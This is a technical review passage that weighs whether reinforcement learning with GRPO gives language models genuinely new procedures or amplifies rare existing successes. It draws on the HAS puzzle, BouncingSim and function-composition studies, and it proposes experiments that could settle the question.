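Better measurements still would not show where an improvement came from. When a problem is in the training set, the model may have learned from its own rare successes on it or from practice on related problems. Leaving the problem out of training rules out the first possibility. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' test problems were left out, so any real gains on them must have come from practice on other problems.

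A correct final answer is also weak evidence of how the model found it. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box the model drew, not only in the expected place, the base model's scores rose on every test set, so better formatting can explain part of the apparent gain here too. To find out whether a newly solved problem involved a different method, researchers have to read the solutions and compare them with the base model's attempts.

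## Was a new procedure learned?

Sun and colleagues conclude from the HAS jump that reinforcement learning can give a model strategies it could not previously carry out. Their case has four premises:

1. The base model solved no HAS puzzles in 128 attempts.
2. The puzzles and their language were new, so the model could not have recalled the solutions.
3. After training, the model solved essentially every test puzzle, which is far more than a small improvement to an existing skill.
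4. What a model learns in this way carries over to problems outside its training set.

The case for amplification also has four:

1. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO can reinforce only correct programs that the model has already written.
2. The initial evaluation was too small to rule out rare correct programs.
3. Growth from rare successes produces the same plateau and jump.
4. The base model already knew the main parts of the solution.

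All eight premises could be true at once. A model can fail 128 times, know most of the parts, and still write a correct program once in 10,000 attempts. The dispute therefore depends on how often the base model would have written a correct program and on how training used the programs the model wrote.

### Correct programs hidden in the plateau

If the initial evaluation covered all 100 test puzzles, its 12,800 failures are consistent with an average success probability of up to about 0.02%. The plateau lasted 450 steps with 768 rollouts each, or 345,600 attempts. A success probability of 0.01% would have produced about 35 correct programs over those attempts, and 0.1% about 350. Sun and colleagues put the rate below 1%, so there could have been almost 3,500.

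But those attempts came from the warmed-up model, so they don't show whether the base model could write correct programs.

GRPO left the warmed-up model essentially unchanged after steps in which every program failed, so the model could not gradually approach a solution during the plateau without first writing a correct program.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the jump amplified something that the warmed-up model could already produce, because the model must have written a correct program before the first useful update. Either it wrote correct programs early and they slowly became more common, or it wrote none for hundreds of steps and then learned very quickly from the first few. Sun and colleagues describe this differently. They call the plateau an exploration phase and say that the model discovers the key strategy at the end of it.

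For the base model, the failed run with the full-pass reward alone could be more informative than the evaluation. As long as no program passed, that run did not change the model either, so every rollout was another sample from the base model. A completely unsuccessful run would give these limits:

| Steps without a correct program | Attempts | Upper limit on the average success probability |
|---|---|---|
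| 100 | 76,800 | about 1 in 26,000 |
| 450 | 345,600 | about 1 in 115,000 |
| 1,000 | 768,000 | 1 in 256,000 |

Sun and colleagues plot this run and write that it stagnated, but they don't state in the text how long it lasted or how many correct programs it produced. The number matters because a curve can look flat even when a few programs are correct. One correct program every ten steps, for example, would be a rate of 0.013%.

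Even if the count were zero, the base model might still have learned HAS from the full-pass reward. In the growth equations, the wait is inversely proportional to the starting success probability, so if the warm-up made correct programs ten times as common, the base model would have needed about 4,500 steps instead of 450, or roughly two weeks on the same 16 processors.

### What partial credit built

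If the model learned a new procedure, it probably did so during the warm-up, before the jump. When Sun and colleagues trained with the per-test reward, fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test, which is fewer than eight correct programs in 100 steps. A correct program also scores only slightly higher than a near miss under this reward, so the model must have learned mostly from programs that failed.

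An invented example shows how this can produce complete solutions. The BRRR program has four branches that determine where the robot goes when a square does not fit the pattern. The base model's program rejected the robot in all four. Correcting a branch can earn partial credit, because the program then accepts more of the right tapes, such as BBRRR.

Suppose that the base model picks the right destination for each of the four branches 10% of the time, independently. It then gets all four right once in 10,000 attempts on average, so an evaluation with 12,800 attempts has a 28% chance of finding no complete solution. If training with partial credit raises the success rate on each branch to 30%, the model gets all four right in 0.8% of attempts, which is 81 times as often, even though training may never have rewarded a complete solution.

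If the base model started out getting each branch right 1% of the time, it would get all four right once in 100 million attempts, too rarely for any practical evaluation to find a correct program. Partial credit would strengthen the branches in the same way, but the result would count as a new procedure instead of amplification. The two readings can describe the same learning process from different starting rates, and nobody has measured the starting rate on HAS.

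### A new language for a familiar method

The new language does not require a new method, because the base model had already proposed a finite-state machine. For a red square at the start, the model planned to "stay in current state or fail". Staying was correct, but the program it then wrote failed.

The failed program, as Sun and colleagues print it, also omits the word `PULLER_RB`, which the language requires before the name of each state. If the checker enforces this rule, the program would have failed every test even if its branches had been right. Some of the base model's programs must have been valid, since the warm-up was able to learn from partial credit. But syntax errors may account for part of the initial score of zero, and counting them would show how much.

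The near-perfect result after training is good evidence that the model learned a general method, because the right branch after a mismatch depends on the pattern. For GGRBB, a third green square after GG should leave the robot where it is, since the last two greens could still begin the pattern. A program that sends the robot back to the start would wrongly reject GGGRBB. Unless the test tapes rarely include such cases, the model must work out these branches for patterns it has not seen to solve nearly all the test puzzles.

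So memorising the training puzzles can't explain the result, but amplification still can. If a general method at first produces one success in 10,000 attempts, training can make the model use it more often until it solves every puzzle.

### Transfer to new bouncing-ball scenes

Sun and colleagues report HAS results only for unseen puzzles from the same family. Their broader transfer tests used BouncingSim, where the base model already solved some scenes and wrote ordinary Python. No single run combined zero initial success, an unfamiliar task and transfer to a different kind of problem, which weakens the case that the model learned a new procedure.

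The model had trained only on Basic scenes, each with one special feature, such as a rotating container. The table gives its full-pass rates after that training.

| Test scenes | Full-pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of two features | 60–70% |
| Special periodic motion | near zero |

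The combinations are the best evidence of transfer. One required the model to simulate a container that rotates and moves at the same time, though it had trained on these motions only separately. The model's success rate on the combinations was near zero before training, but it did well afterward. Sun and colleagues think this is because it could merge pieces of simulation code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

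An earlier mathematics benchmark from a partly overlapping team, *OMEGA* (2025), gave much weaker results. After training, models often scored above 69% on two skills tested separately, but failed in almost all cases on problems that required both.

The decline on harder scenes suggests that the model did not learn a fully general simulator. In the gravity family, Basic scenes have a container with three or four sides and a ball that moves at 200–400 metres per second. Hard scenes have a smaller container with seven or eight sides, speeds of 800–1,000 metres per second, and tilted gravity. An accurate simulator should handle most of these changes. Many of the trained model's programs probably relied on approximations that work when collisions are rare but fail when they come in quick succession.

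In the periodic scenes, a ball shuttles forever between the parallel walls of two polygons, one inside the other, that rotate together. If each crossing takes time $t$ and the polygons have $n$ sides, this happens when the rotation speed $\omega$ satisfies

$$\omega t = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

for some whole number $k$. With $k=1$, for example, two hexagons turn by 60 degrees during each crossing, so the ball always meets a wall at the same angle.

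Sun and colleagues interpret the near-zero score as a failure to find a qualitatively different solution. But these scenes obey the same physics as the others, so an accurate simulator would solve them without any special strategy. The test also checks positions at many moments, which gives small errors time to build up. The low score may therefore reflect errors in the programs more than an inability to find new strategies.

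### Combining known functions

A stronger test would establish in advance which skills the model has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, attempted this with 25 string-transforming functions, which they gave meaningless names. For example, `func_16` removes repeated neighbouring characters, and `func_15` puts each character in brackets.

The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the separate functions through rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and training the model to reproduce them. The model saw the functions' definitions while it produced the answers, but the researchers deleted the definitions from the prompts before fine-tuning, so it had to memorise what each function's name meant.

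The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that combine two functions, such as `func_15(func_16("aab"))`, whose answer is «a»«b». The model saw only the functions' names and earned a reward if its final string was correct. The training problems combined functions from one set, and the test problems combined functions from another.

This training brought accuracy to 64% on two-function test problems and 27% on three-function problems, which the model had never practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy below 25% on two-function problems and near zero on three-function ones. Training on a mixture of single and paired functions raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%.

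The improvement extended only partly to longer chains. A model that applied each function correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 64% of two-function problems and 51% of three-function problems. The trained model solved only 27% of the three-function problems, perhaps because the strings get longer and harder to transform along the way.

The skill also helped on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 95, 14 and 18 to make 99. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems. After training on combinations of string functions, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown basics failed completely.

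Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct answers, on the same two-function problems. Accuracy reached only 15% on problems with two functions and never exceeded 2.6% on problems with three. If reinforcement learning only copied rare successes, one would expect rejection fine-tuning to work about as well.

Abdulsalam and colleagues offer an explanation based on GRPO's use of failures. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group succeed, and that some feature, such as an invalid shortcut, appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. From the GRPO advantages, the total push on that feature is proportional to

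$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If the shortcut appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it less common. Rejection fine-tuning trains on only the four successes and copies the shortcut from two of them. In the letter-rewriting task, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts. GRPO can therefore outperform rejection fine-tuning by selecting better among the model's attempts, so better results alone do not show that the successful method was new.

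Combining known functions could also be considered reuse. Yuan and colleagues count it as new because they define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. But their starting model could already solve many two-function problems in enough attempts, and about 5% of three-function problems in a single attempt. It sometimes applied the inner function first and passed the result to the outer one, which is the procedure it needed. Training made that procedure more common, which is amplification as defined here.

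The model's mistakes changed as this would predict. On three-function problems, the starting model mostly left out part of the combination or got its structure wrong. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it no longer left out parts of the combination, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

The longer problems are harder to classify. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the dispute over pass@$k$ for mathematics. Yuan and colleagues regard the growing lead as clear evidence of a new skill. But a problem that the starting model failed 1,024 times could still have a success probability of 0.3%, so a more reliable version of an old procedure could also explain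 the growing lead.

### When composition has to come first

In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning did not teach composition from scratch. A model that could solve single calculations in a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own arithmetic) was then trained on chains of three to five of them. It improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise. The researchers say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

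Different starting success rates may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part chains, which their model sometimes solved. A model that has never practised chains may never solve one with three to five parts, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Starting reinforcement learning with two-part chains would test this.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found a similar limit in a programming language with 119 basic operations. The base model could not solve the tasks before fine-tuning. It learned to combine operations only from examples that no shorter program could solve. When a shorter program could solve every example, the model solved nothing in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning preserved the skill learned in fine-tuning but did not extend it.

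Other studies found that training on combined tasks helps models solve new combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. A four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

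*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions with structures they had not seen in training. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. This order suggests that models reuse smaller calculations as parts of larger ones, and that some ways of combining them are much harder than others.

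The letter-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues provides the best evidence that a model learned a new procedure, because its pretraining corpus contained no combined steps. On the two hardest test sets, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, so its average success probability was at most about one in 11,000. The researchers could also check every step, so they knew that the trained model used valid combinations rather than reaching the right letter by luck.

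The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, when it was trained to simplify logical circuits. After GRPO, 16 attempts were enough for it to find valid shortened solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied the new steps to variables it had not trained on.

Models generalise imperfectly and sometimes write steps that never appeared in their training corpus. Many of these steps are invalid, but GRPO can reinforce the few that work. GRPO would then be amplifying a step the model already sampled, even though that step is new relative to the training data.

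### Tests that could decide

Researchers could take correct programs from the end of the HAS run and calculate their probability under the base model and under checkpoints saved during the plateau. If the probability was measurable at the start and climbed steadily, amplification would explain the jump. If it was negligible under the base model and rose sharply during the warm-up, the model probably learned the solution through partial credit. The probability of an entire program would understate how likely the model is to use that method, since the same method can be written in many ways. Scoring only the decisive choices, such as the four mismatch branches, would reduce this problem.

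According to Sun and colleagues, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, to argue that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the exact probability of the right action before and after training in their key-and-hammer game. Sun and colleagues report no such scores for HAS.

Repeated runs from saved checkpoints could show whether progress had accumulated during the plateau. If the jump depended on one lucky program that had not yet appeared, runs from step 400 should take about as long to jump as runs from step 0, and the time should vary widely between seeds. If correct programs had already been becoming more common, runs from step 400 should jump soon and at similar times. In the key-and-hammer game, continuing a run worked better than restarting it, which suggests that progress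 had accumulated. Abdulsalam and colleagues averaged their main results over three seeds, but Sun and colleagues list only one seed for HAS and report no repeated runs from checkpoints saved during the plateau.

In a third test, researchers could discard every fully correct program produced during the HAS warm-up, fewer than eight in 100 steps if the reported rate is right. If the later jump still occurred, the model must have learned the solution from partial credit on failed programs. If the jump disappeared in repeated runs, the model needed those few correct programs. Researchers would have to discard correct programs for all the puzzles, because a model can learn a rule on one problem from successes on others, as it did in the key-and-hammer game.

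Sun and colleagues did not run this test, though the earlier jump in their replay experiment suggests that correct programs were in short supply.

Finally, researchers could train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity just before it writes the branch for a mismatch, to predict that branch's correct destination. If the probe worked equally well on the base model and the trained model, training may mainly have taught the model to use information it already had. But a probe can also learn to calculate the destination itself, so researchers would need to alter the internal activity and check whether the program changes accordingly. Nanda and colleagues did comparable work on a small network that showed grokking in the original sense, but Sun and colleagues report no internal measurements across the HAS jump.
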